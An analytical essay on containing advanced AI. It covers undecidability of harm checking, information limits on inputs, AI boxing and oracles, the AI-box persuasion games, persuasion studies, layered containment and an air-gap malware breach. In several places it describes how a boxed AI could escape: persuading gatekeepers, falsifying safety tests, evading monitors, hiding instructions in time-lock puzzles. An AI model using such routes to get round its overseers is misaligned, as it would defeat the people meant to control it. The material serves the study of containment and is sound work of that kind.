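In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply computability theory to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. They imagine that its keepers isolate it and use a checker to decide whether running it would harm anyone. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

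A perfect harm checker could be used to determine whether any program T stops on any input I. The method is to build a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T stops, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every T and I, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

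Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program, that the state of the world can supply any input and that the machine has at least one way to harm people. They define containment as a strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Keeping the machine permanently switched off would protect everyone but would not meet this definition, because it would also stop harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect sorting of harmful from harmless behaviour but not a policy of refusing everything doubtful, so the paper's title overstates the result.

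The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, either. An ordinary laptop can run any program, as far as its memory allows. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They doubt that such practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the reason would have to be what such a machine could do or want, since computability theory applies equally to it and the phone.

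The argument by Alfonseca and colleagues concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers can build restricted ones. They accept that formal verification works for some of these, such as programs that schedule trains, but they think a machine meant to tackle epidemics or climate change could not be so limited. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree that no general method can check an arbitrary AI. They propose building AI systems from operations already proved safe and requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps. The disagreement is about whether a system built that way could be capable enough to be useful, which the undecidability proofs do not address.

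### Refusal, time limits and tools

Linux already uses conservative refusal by loading small extension programs into the core of the operating system only if a verifier can prove them safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, cites this as a check that works by rejecting some safe programs along with the unsafe ones. He tested a cruder rule on very small model programs, refusing any that contained a forbidden operation, even if the program would never reach it. The rule accepted no unsafe programs, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe programs with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five.

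Pérez-Acle also shows why the errors are one-sided. Anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see it break the rule, but no amount of watching can confirm that every safe program is safe. One of his examples searches for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved when he wrote, holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Certifying the program as safe would therefore mean proving the conjecture.

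A time limit makes the question decidable, because the checker can run the program in a sandbox until the time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs, so it cannot always be much faster than the sandbox. Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar conclusion for AI agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. With limits on memory and running time, safety becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer with modest memory can solve given unlimited time.

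They also consider an agent that may use only approved tools. This restriction gives little protection if one of the tools is a code interpreter, since the agent can pass it a harmful program as data. This applies Cohen's point about data and programs to agents that use tools. Franco and Gershenson extend it to a chatbot that persuades a person to do something harmful, with the person as the interpreter. That analogy is looser because a person, unlike a code interpreter, can refuse.

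The invoice agent has no code interpreter, and reading one invoice takes a limited amount of computation, so undecidability does not prevent the company from finding out what the agent will propose. It can run the agent in the sandbox and look. However, the company may not know whether the bank account in the proposal belongs to the supplier. More computing power would not settle that, though a phone call to the supplier might. The gatekeeper in Pérez-Acle's theorem has a different problem, because it has the rule but cannot compute the answer.

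### Worst cases and failure rates

An undecidability proof shows only that every checker fails at least once, so it does not distinguish a checker that errs once in a trillion programs from one that errs half the time. Alfonseca and colleagues say that, at best, people would have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Such a rate might be acceptable for checking invoices, but much less so for protecting a machine that might not recover from its first mistake.

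Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to measure how often ordinary programs are unsafe, and found that 1.6% were. Watching each program for eight steps caught every unsafe program that was four instructions long but missed 30.2% of those with 24 instructions. Watching for 128 steps caught every unsafe program at all the lengths he tried. He then gave each of eight checkers a program written to defeat it, at eight different time limits. The one checker that used the whole time limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. He concludes that the difficulty is "adversarial, not typical".

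The main reason not to dismiss these theorems as being about freak cases is that an attacker will look for those cases on purpose rather than pick inputs at random. But the theorems don't show that a real attacker could find one. The self-referring program works because it can run a copy of the checker that examines it. A supplier who sends in a PDF will not usually have the company's checker, and a PDF without scripts couldn't run it. The proofs therefore don't give a failure rate for random inputs or deliberate attacks, and researchers have had to measure the rate for deliberate attacks by attacking real agents.

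*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a practical attack because its argument needs no self-reference. It uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. An attacker could hide instructions in a puzzle that a large model has time to solve but a faster filter does not. If such puzzles are as secure as cryptographers believe, then for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model would be unable to distinguish hostile prompts from innocent ones.

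Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from software on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed only theoretical. The precedent is a reason to take the result seriously, but it does not show that any model now in use would solve a hidden puzzle and obey what it found. For the invoice company, the result is mainly a reason not to rely on a filter much weaker than the agent it protects, since the agent may understand something in an invoice that the filter cannot.

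## How much a limited input can change, counted in bits

The company could limit how much a supplier can write in an invoice instead of judging what the invoice means. Unlike a filter, a limit on length holds however clever the supplier is. Bits, which Lampson and Gligor used to measure leaks, can also measure input. One bit is a choice between two options, and n bits are a choice among 2ⁿ.

### Counting the possible behaviours

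A deterministic program always does the same thing when it receives the same input. If such a program never changes and its only input is n bits from an outsider, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs and each leads to one behaviour, so the outsider can produce at most 2ⁿ behaviours. The real number may be much lower, because many inputs can have the same effect.

Suppose the invoice agent reads a supplier's note of exactly 1,000 characters, padded with spaces if needed, in an alphabet of 64 symbols. Each character carries up to six bits (2⁶ = 64), so the note carries up to 6,000 bits. If the company replaced the note with a field that allows only "full delivery", "part delivery" or "final delivery", the supplier could send at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

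| What the outsider controls | Bits, at most | Behaviours, at most |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no box | 1 | 2 |
| A field with three permitted values | 1.58 | 3 |
| A choice among 300 registered suppliers | 8.2 | 300 |
| The 14 digits of a UK sort code and account number | 46.5 | 10¹⁴ |
| 100 three-value fields, all remembered | 158 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| A 1,000-character note | 6,000 | 10¹⁸⁰⁶ |

If the agent starts afresh for each invoice, each proposal can depend on only one of the 100 fields, so the supplier has three options each time. If the agent remembers them all, its hundredth proposal can depend on any combination of 100 answers, which together carry as much information as 26 characters of free text. Starting afresh prevents this only if the information doesn't reach later sessions another way. For example, an approved payment changes the balance left on an order, and the agent reads that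 balance next time.

The count must also include everything the program can detect. A 100-kilobyte PDF contains 800,000 bits, most of which never appear as words on the page, and the supplier chooses the file name and when to send it. The bound applies only if the agent's other inputs, such as the order, stay the same. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so each note leads to a set of probabilities for the possible replies instead of a single reply, and the bound limits the number of such sets.

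Much of the input may never affect the result. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, use "contamination" for the amount of untrusted information that reaches a trusted output. If the agent could answer only "approve", "reject" or "query", one answer could carry at most about 1.58 bits of the 6,000-bit note. They also show that adding up the contamination from repeated runs can overstate the total. In their example, a program reveals one bit of an untrusted number, then two bits that include the first one again, so the sum is three bits although only two different bits were revealed.

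Clarkson and Schneider use a separate measure, "suppression", for how much of the correct output is lost. If an agent copies a supplier's remark next to the correct account number, it contaminates its output but suppresses nothing, and the clerk can ignore the remark. If the agent replaces the account number, it also suppresses the information the clerk needed.

### One bit can be enough

The bound limits how many outcomes an outsider can choose from, but not how bad those outcomes are. If one bit decides whether an invoice is paid, a thief needs only one bit to get a £5 million invoice paid, the same as for a £50 one. Naming a new bank account takes 46.5 bits, or eight characters of the note, while sending the money to the wrong one of 300 registered suppliers takes 8.2 bits.

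The bound is still useful because somebody can check a short enough list of behaviours. The company could not test every one of 10¹⁸⁰⁶ notes, but with three permitted values and 10,000 open orders, it could run a deterministic agent on all 30,000 combinations and compare each proposal with the order. If every proposal were acceptable, no supplier could do harm through that field until the orders or the agent changed.

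### Input boxing

The same kind of counting might help against a contained system that learns enough from its inputs to escape. AI boxing keeps a powerful AI isolated except for a narrow channel to its operators. Most boxing proposals concentrate on what the AI can send out, but one, input boxing, would limit the information it can obtain.

Supporters of input boxing make no assumption that the AI will overlook anything. They suppose that it draws every conclusion its data allow, and keep a running account:

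information held = starting knowledge + information received − information used

The AI counts as boxed while it holds less information than the minimum a given escape requires, regardless of its intelligence. Subtracting information the AI has already used is doubtful for facts that stay true, since an AI that has used a password still knows it, so a cautious operator would leave out the subtraction.

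Measuring how much information comes in would be hard in practice. A low-resolution camera meant to show the AI written instructions might also pick up vibrations from nearby voices. Operators could accept more information if they removed only the parts useful for escape. But they would have to recognise those parts, and they would lose the guarantee that comes from limiting the total.

The mathematical support for input boxing comes from control theory, the study of how one system can steer another. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure control by the fall in a system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its state in bits. They prove that

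ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve if it observes the system first, and ΔH_open is the most it can achieve without observing it. I(X;C) is the number of bits the controller C gains about the system X. Each bit gained can therefore reduce the entropy by at most one bit more than is possible without observation.

Their simplest example works like a lamp behind a closed door, with a button that toggles it on or off. If both states are equally likely, pressing the button blindly leaves the chances at 50/50. Someone who looks first gains one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the lamp ends up off. Someone with a separate "off" button could do the same without looking.

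That second kind of button is a problem for input boxing because a program that can erase a disk can remove all uncertainty about the disk's contents without reading any of them. Limiting the information it receives therefore does not prevent the damage. The theorem also covers only a single action, though *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports that researchers have since obtained similar results for repeated actions. Because the theorem limits entropy, someone would have to work out what an escape involves before using it to calculate the minimum amount of information an escape requires.

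### The short password

Observing n more bits can give a system far more than n more bits of influence over the world. Suppose a system can send a million-bit message, but the message gets through only if the system also supplies a random 50-bit password. Without the password, its guess has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of being right, so on average it conveys roughly a billionth of a bit. Once it has observed the password, it conveys the full million bits, so 50 bits of observation have added almost a million bits of influence.

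This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem because of how they define blind control. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines ΔH_open as the largest entropy reduction a controller could achieve blindly from any initial distribution of states. That includes a distribution in which the password is certain to be the one the controller tries. If unlocking the channel lets the controller overwrite a million random bits, ΔH_open is already a million bits, and knowing the password raises the limit by only 50. The limit is therefore too high to give much protection to anything behind a lock.

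Supporters of input boxing reply that a password is valuable because of what the AI can do next, such as gathering more information, and that the box would restrict this too. They argue that at any moment the AI can use only the password and what it already knew. This is a good answer for an AI that knows very little. But the million-bit message could come entirely from what the AI already knew, in which case the password releases all of it. People also commonly build locks of this kind so that a short secret will have a large effect, as in a company's payment system.

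The reply therefore depends on keeping the starting knowledge small. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had already suggested using an advanced AI to produce the most compact system that can still learn well, and then teaching that system only what its speciality requires. Operators would restart it from a saved copy so that information from its tasks did not build up. Drexler points out that some facts cannot be worked out by reasoning alone. A system that had never encountered English could not deduce an English dictionary, because the vocabulary is an accident of history. But he warns that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge.

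### How much a clever reader can infer

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a short story about how much people could infer from a limited input. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits. They work out that the bits form a picture, and eventually that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals and help them infer the physics of that space.

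The senders are slow and rather dim beings who are probably running the humans' universe as a simulation. When the senders finally explain how to reply, the humans pretend to be stupid, learn the senders' psychology and persuade them to grant internet access. The humans then have a stranger mix chemicals that build tiny machines in the senders' world. The humans are in the position of a boxed AI, and all this takes them half a billion years, which is three days for the senders.

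Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But at that rate, 20 bits would be enough to pick one theory out of a million. He argues that people wrongly assume the limit on inference must be near what humans achieve. In his boldest example, a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

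A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed the example in 2023. He grants that the first few frames would teach the AI a great deal, perhaps including that objects exist in three dimensions. Later frames would add much less, because the twenty-first mostly repeats the first twenty. Many theories would also fit the frames. The apple might fall because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on everything equally. To favour Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that an enormous unseen mass lay somewhere out of view.

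More thought cannot replace a missing measurement. Two apples attract each other, but a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, so a webcam would never reveal the attraction. Henry Cavendish detected the pull between objects in a laboratory only by building special equipment that kept out the wind. titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, generated by code that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Nobody could validly deduce relativity from those pictures, because the code that produced them didn't include it.

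Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that the AI would be considering relativity, and titotal shows that the frames could not single it out from other theories. Containment depends heavily on whether the AI can test its guesses. An AI with several theories about its surroundings and only one chance to act may well choose wrongly. The humans in the story could watch how the senders responded and correct their mistakes before trying to escape. titotal adds that no real advanced AI would have as little data as the one in the example.

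*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another criticism of the apple claim, argues that a mind can skip steps only by reusing knowledge "that came from somewhere else". This is a serious objection to a superintelligence starting from nothing, but today's language models already have such knowledge from training.

### Models that already know about the world

A language model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 160 billion bits, about 27 million times the size of the supplier's 6,000-bit note. Storage size gives only a rough upper limit on how much information a model holds, but training has given these models a lot of information about computers, business and how people respond to requests. If an escape depends mainly on that sort of information, the model may hold enough before it reads its first invoice, in which case shortening the invoices would not contain it.

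Limits on input can still protect facts that training did not supply. If the company generates a random 50-bit password after the model's training has ended, the model cannot work it out, however intelligent it is, as long as none of its input depends on the password and it cannot try a vast number of guesses. The clerk's habits are less safe, because a model can guess at them from training data about clerks in general.

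The model's prior knowledge also changes what an outsider can do with a short message. Suppose the invoice form has a two-letter country code and the agent drafts a reply in that country's language. A supplier who enters "FR" gets a full letter in French, which the model learned in training. There are 676 possible codes, so the supplier contributes at most 9.4 bits and can obtain at most 676 different letters if everything else stays the same. The company can use the bit count to work out how many letters it would have to check, but somebody still has to read them to find out whether any would do harm.

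## AI boxing arguments and the trials with human gatekeepers

In writing about AI boxing, the gatekeeper is the person who reads a boxed AI's output, as the clerk does at the invoice company, and who could release the AI. The gatekeeper is an interpreter who takes in the AI's words and produces a decision. Those words are a required input, because an AI is useless if nobody reads its output. Much of the argument about boxing is therefore about whether a person can safely read something written by a much cleverer author.

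### A sealed world and its observers

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2010 building the first very capable AI systems inside virtual worlds simulated on a computer. An AI could act freely there without affecting anything outside, and its makers could watch it before deciding whether to let it out. In the ideal version, which he called leakproof, nothing would escape. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his conclusion that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". The makers must observe the AI to get anything from it, and whatever they observe has leaked out and may affect what they do next.

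Chalmers argued that the makers would also have to stop information from leaking in. A superintelligence with access to human writing could learn enough psychology to work out what behaviour would make its observers release it, and it would not need to speak to them. The makers can withhold the writing, but the quirks of the virtual world they designed may still reveal something about them.

A sealed world shuts out hostile strangers, because nobody outside the project writes anything the AI reads. It also limits what the AI can learn about its confinement, but the AI could still try to escape by influencing the people watching it. The invoice company could not use such a box, since an AI that had never been exposed to human language could not read an invoice.

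Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems. He thought they were almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body, and he expected them to allow at least an initial period of observation. *On Controllability of AI* is more pessimistic and repeats the claim that researchers generally agree confinement cannot last. It cites only a few published opinions in support. One is Chalmers's, which concerned a superintelligence and so is weaker evidence about a system only slightly more capable than the people confining it.

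### Machines that only answer questions

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a less isolated design, an "Oracle AI" that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle cannot move money or send email, so it can do harm only through someone who acts on its answers. It can also learn about the people using it from the questions they ask.

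In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) addressed Chalmers's problem with a protocol meant to let people benefit from a superintelligence while delaying any harm. It relies on "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI's help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI only which to try first. The answer is a single bit, which leaves very little room for a hidden message or persuasion.

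If exactly one of the cures works, a scientist with an honest AI has the cure in three years. Tossing a coin would take four and a half years on average. In the worst case, a hostile AI that knows the right answer gives the wrong one, and the cure takes six years. The question is safe in that the AI can't prevent the cure, but the answer can still leave the scientist worse off than a coin toss would.

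This protection depends on somebody knowing beforehand that both options are harmless. The company could safely ask which of two genuine invoices to pay first, but not whether an invoice is genuine, because one of the answers may send money to a thief. People would also have to keep to the protocol after a run of useful answers, when they would be increasingly tempted to allow longer ones.

Another approach is to remove the oracle's incentive to persuade anyone. A counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody will read it. One way to build one is to hide a few answers at random and score only those, using facts that emerge later. An oracle that maximizes only its score would then gain nothing by manipulating its readers. The method works only if the true answers turn up without the oracle's help and training does produce an oracle that maximizes its score. It also doesn't protect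 against hostile data, because a forged invoice can mislead an oracle whether or not anyone reads the answer.

Bostrom returned to these methods in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Alfonseca and colleagues summarise his view, even limiting communication to a minimum cannot guarantee safety. Complete isolation, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, would mean giving up the machine's benefits. Bostrom also considered tripwires, which monitor an AI and shut it down if it seems to be behaving dangerously. They might catch an escape in progress, but only if their designers know what signs to look for.

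### Containment in a working laboratory

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treated boxing as a job for security engineers. They argued that an air gap is not enough, because an AI on a computer disconnected from the internet could still falsify its safety tests, interfere with the monitoring or alter the hardware so that it persists. They also noted that researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in every major sandboxing and virtual-machine product within the previous two years.

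*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* recommends using several dissimilar barriers at once, so that a bug in one would not let the AI through the others. The alarms would be in the outer barriers, where the AI could neither disable them easily nor learn how they worked. The paper describes three levels of containment, because stronger measures cost more and researchers will not use a box that ruins their work.

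| Level | Who might use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Teams that do not expect to reach human-level AI | Firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes |
| Medium | Teams that may be near human level | No information about the researchers carried between runs; live outside supervision, tested with drills |
| Heavy | Teams with a superintelligence | A few yes/no answers, shuffled before anyone sees them; computation on encrypted data; a very inaccessible data centre |

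Babcock and colleagues expected competition to rule out heavy containment, because a team that adopted it would fall behind its rivals. They saw containment at any level as a temporary way to keep people safe while researchers tested an AI. Eventually the AI would not need containment, because it would have learned human values and would help people correct its faults.

That plan conflicts with keeping the AI ignorant. The guidelines advise withholding personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for the software around the AI. Secrecy is more practical here than for a public website, because the researchers control everything the AI learns from. But an AI cannot learn what people value without information about people, and the same information would help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues hoped that some subset of this information might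 be enough for learning values but too little for manipulation. They still expected value learning to make secrecy less effective. Most of today's language models have already been trained on material about psychology and computer security.

Only a few people need to deal with a boxed AI directly, and a laboratory can screen and train them. This makes the laboratory's task easier than protecting a large company where every employee reads email. But those few people might face extremely clever trickery. The AI might also get a message to someone with no training, who would not realise that plugging in a cable was dangerous. An employee might even release the AI for ideological reasons, without any persuasion from it.

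### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky designed a game to challenge people who were sure they could refuse to let an AI out. One player is the AI and the other is the gatekeeper, and they talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The AI wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets it out. Yudkowsky first played the AI in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, promising him $10 if he held out, and again that July against David McFadzean for $20. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* reports that both released him. Three later games had stakes of up to $5,000, and Yudkowsky lost two of them.

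He wrote down detailed rules only after the second game. Some of them make the AI player's job harder than a real AI's would be. The player may not offer real money or make real threats. The player also does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by persuading the gatekeeper to build something from a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

Other rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper must stay in the conversation, may not consult friends, and has sole authority to open the box. The AI player also decides the results of all tests, and so can overrule a gatekeeper who says that a test has shown the AI's cancer cure to be poisonous. A real laboratory could use committees, independent tests and a rule allowing any reader to walk away. The game leaves these out because Yudkowsky wanted to test a narrower claim, that text alone could change the mind of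 someone who had resolved not to change it.

The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read the winning argument would say it would never have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the argument was one a real AI could use or one that works only between two people who know they are playing a game. Hal Finney, who had read the rules, suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was.

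We can learn almost nothing from three releases in five games about how often gatekeepers would fail. Even if the five players had been a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. But they were not, because Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded. Such people might be unusually stubborn, or unusually interested in the argument. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Yampolskiy judged the games unscientific and set up to show that confinement is impossible.

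More games have not fixed the problem. According to the online forum LessWrong, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games and won many of them. He approached the other players himself and set no time limit, so his results can't easily be combined with Yudkowsky's. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports playing once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, then changing the rules because the original ones seemed inadequate. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's loss. In *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, a player describes preparing a new strategy for the AI's side and failing with it. Nobody knows how many games went unreported.

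The stakes are another weakness of the trials. A gatekeeper who will lose a few dollars, or nothing, has little reason to resist a clever argument. A larger sum gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse, but that reason is unrelated to the story, in which releasing the AI might seem right. A real gatekeeper would believe that lives depended on the choice, while the players can only pretend to believe this.

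The games are evidence against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to say no can always keep to it. A box has to hold through every conversation, so even a low failure rate can be enough for the AI to get out. If a gatekeeper had a 1% chance of giving in on any one day, independently of other days, the chance of at least one release in 100 days would be about 63%. The games can't show whether the real daily chance is 1%, 50% or one in a million.

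### Measured persuasion and the decision to release

In 2022, long conversations with Google's language model LaMDA convinced Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, that the model was sentient. He published some of the conversations and invited a lawyer to represent the model, and Google dismissed him. His case shows that a technically informed reader can take serious risks on behalf of a system that nobody has shown to be seeking release, though a single case cannot show how often that happens.

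Controlled trials can measure persuasion far more precisely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The experimenters compared these ratings with those of people who had not had the persuasive conversation. They estimated that a model set up to be as persuasive as possible would shift people's agreement by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

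Extra training for persuasion made the models as much as 51% more persuasive, and better prompting made them as much as 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. The changes that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. Checking facts may not be enough to protect a gatekeeper, because it takes longer than reading, and by then the conversation has already had its effect.

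Conversation with a language model can also weaken firmly held beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a model that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The model was arguing for conclusions that the evidence supported, so the trial doesn't show that a model could persuade people of false ones equally well.

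A gatekeeper can become more sympathetic to releasing an AI and still refuse to do it. If a gatekeeper rates the statement "I should let this AI out" at 5 out of 100, a shift of 26 points would raise the rating to 31, which is still disagreement. The participants in these trials also lost nothing by moving a slider, whereas a gatekeeper who released an AI would be breaking a rule, probably with colleagues watching, after a warning that the AI might try to persuade them.

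These differences suggest that release is harder than the averages imply, but others suggest it is easier. An average doesn't show how easily the most persuadable person in a thousand could be convinced, and an AI that talks to many people needs to convince only one. The trials also used short conversations with models that are not superintelligent. A gatekeeper might also help an AI escape without changing their mind about releasing it. The invoice clerk, for example, only has to find one explanation plausible.

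### Messages from an unknown sender

Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have considered a purer form of this problem, in which they would know nothing about a message's sender and could not question it or check its record. In *Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?* (2006), the physicist Richard Carrigan asked whether such a signal might harm the computers that received it, much as a virus does. He compared the danger to biological contamination from space and argued that researchers should consider protecting their computers before a signal arrives.

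Michael Hippke and John Learned argued in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) that no precaution could make a complex message certainly safe. Printing a short message and examining it on paper would protect computers but not readers, because a threat to destroy the Sun could cause panic even if it were false. A long or compressed message might need a computer to display or unpack it. If the message included instructions for unpacking it, following them would mean running code from an unknown sender.

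In one thought experiment, a message contains an AI, which the recipients run on an isolated computer on the Moon, ready to destroy it if anything goes wrong. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power. Accepting seems reasonable, but it starts a series of trades with no obvious stopping point. If the cure is a design for tiny machines that nobody understands, people must decide whether to build them. Even if the authorities refuse every offer, the AI may make one to a guard whose child is ill.

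"Impossible" here means that nobody can guarantee safety, as in the undecidability proofs. Hippke and Learned considered the risk very small and the possible benefits large, and encouraged people to read any message that came. Only someone who could accept no risk at all would destroy a complex message unread. Most businesses make a similar judgement about their post, but they can estimate the risk from the many letters they have received, and nobody has any extraterrestrial messages from which to make such an estimate.

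The invoice company is better placed because it can phone the supplier. That check works because the supplier exists independently of the message and someone at the company has dealt with them before.

### Layers, short runs and modest intelligence

Boxing is easiest to defend when it isn't expected to hold a superintelligence forever. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 containment measures and arranges them in layers, like the safety systems of a nuclear power station. The first layer is a design that fails harmlessly. The second limits the AI's ability to improve itself and monitors it for signs of rebellion, and the third isolates it from the outside world. The fourth is a set of ways to stop an AI that has already escaped.

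If four layers each fail 10% of the time, and fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 times (0.1⁴ = 0.0001). This figure depends on the failures being independent. If one operator can switch off all the layers, and the AI has a 1% chance of persuading that operator, the overall risk is slightly more than 1%, about a hundred times higher, and better layers can't bring it below 1%. Turchin acknowledges a related objection from Yudkowsky, that an agent powerful enough to get through one barrier may get through them all.

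The second layer depends on timing. A treacherous turn is the moment when an AI starts working against its owners, and Turchin points out that an AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them. That decision might therefore be visible briefly, perhaps for only a millisecond, and an automatic system could then shut the AI down. Self-improvement might also be noticeable, since an AI that ran a model of itself would more than double its use of computing power. Turchin admits that the internal processes of most neural networks are too opaque to read, so an AI's decision to hide its thoughts may not be detectable.

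Turchin also suggests giving the same task to several differently built AIs and having a simpler program raise an alarm if one answer is very different from the others. But a system's output may also influence an automated monitor that reads it. Using more systems also creates more chances of escape. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), a proposal to keep many superintelligences in separate boxes while aligning them with human goals, lists this among its limitations. If each of 20 boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 18%.

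Turchin's most practical idea is to limit how many questions people ask an oracle. Suppose each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If people ask 1,000 questions, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90% (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A few hundred questions might be enough for some important scientific problems, and people could ask even fewer if they used the oracle to write a simpler program that did the rest of the work. But that program would be a much longer output than a yes or no, and someone would have to make sure it did only what it was supposed to.

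Rationing does not suit routine work. An agent that handled 500 invoices a day would use up the 1,000 questions in two days. Over 250 working days it would read 125,000 invoices, and at the same error rate it would make about 12 serious mistakes. The company can survive a dozen wrong payments, and may recover many of them, but it could not run an AI on the same terms if the first serious mistake might be catastrophic.

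Turchin therefore sees boxing as a way to get work from systems near human level and to prevent the creation of a superintelligence that no box would hold. He imagines an oracle with an IQ of 100, which people could consult a billion times without its taking over the world, although it might still cause ordinary accidents. With an IQ of 1,000, it would be too dangerous to consult even once. IQ doesn't really extend that far, and he accepts that it is a poor measure of machine intelligence. The layers can be expected to hold below some threshold between these two levels. Turchin does not know where it is, and an operator who tried to find it by testing increasingly capable systems would have to run one that exceeded it.

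## Case reports of air-gap breaches and hostile files

Nobody has yet had to contain a superintelligence, but governments have isolated computers for decades, and intruders have still got into some of them. The published reports concern malware, software written to damage or spy on the computers it runs on. In the best-documented cases, the malware crossed the air gap on something staff carried as part of their work.

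### A flash drive in a classified network

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a signal from inside the military's classified networks, where a program was trying to contact its maker. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reconstructed the breach from interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation. The program had infected SIPRNet, which carries secret material, and JWICS, which carries top-secret intelligence. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and a Finnish security firm had named it agent.btz. It had circulated on the internet for months, and in June it had turned up on the military computers of a NATO government.

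An infected computer copied the worm to every flash drive that anyone plugged into it, and the drive carried the copy to the next machine. At the time, Windows had a feature called autorun, which could start a program on a drive as soon as someone plugged it in.

Troops used flash drives because they often had no better way to move a file. *Under Worm Assault, Military Bans Disks, USB Drives* (Shachtman, 2008) reported that bandwidth was scarce in the field and the networks were unreliable. FCW's *Information at war* (2008) describes soldiers in remote areas carrying files between computers. Officers used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports on past operations. According to *Lynn* (Garamone, 2010), a Defense Department news report, the breach occurred when someone in the Middle East used a drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. People who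 worked on the isolated classified network needed data from outside it.

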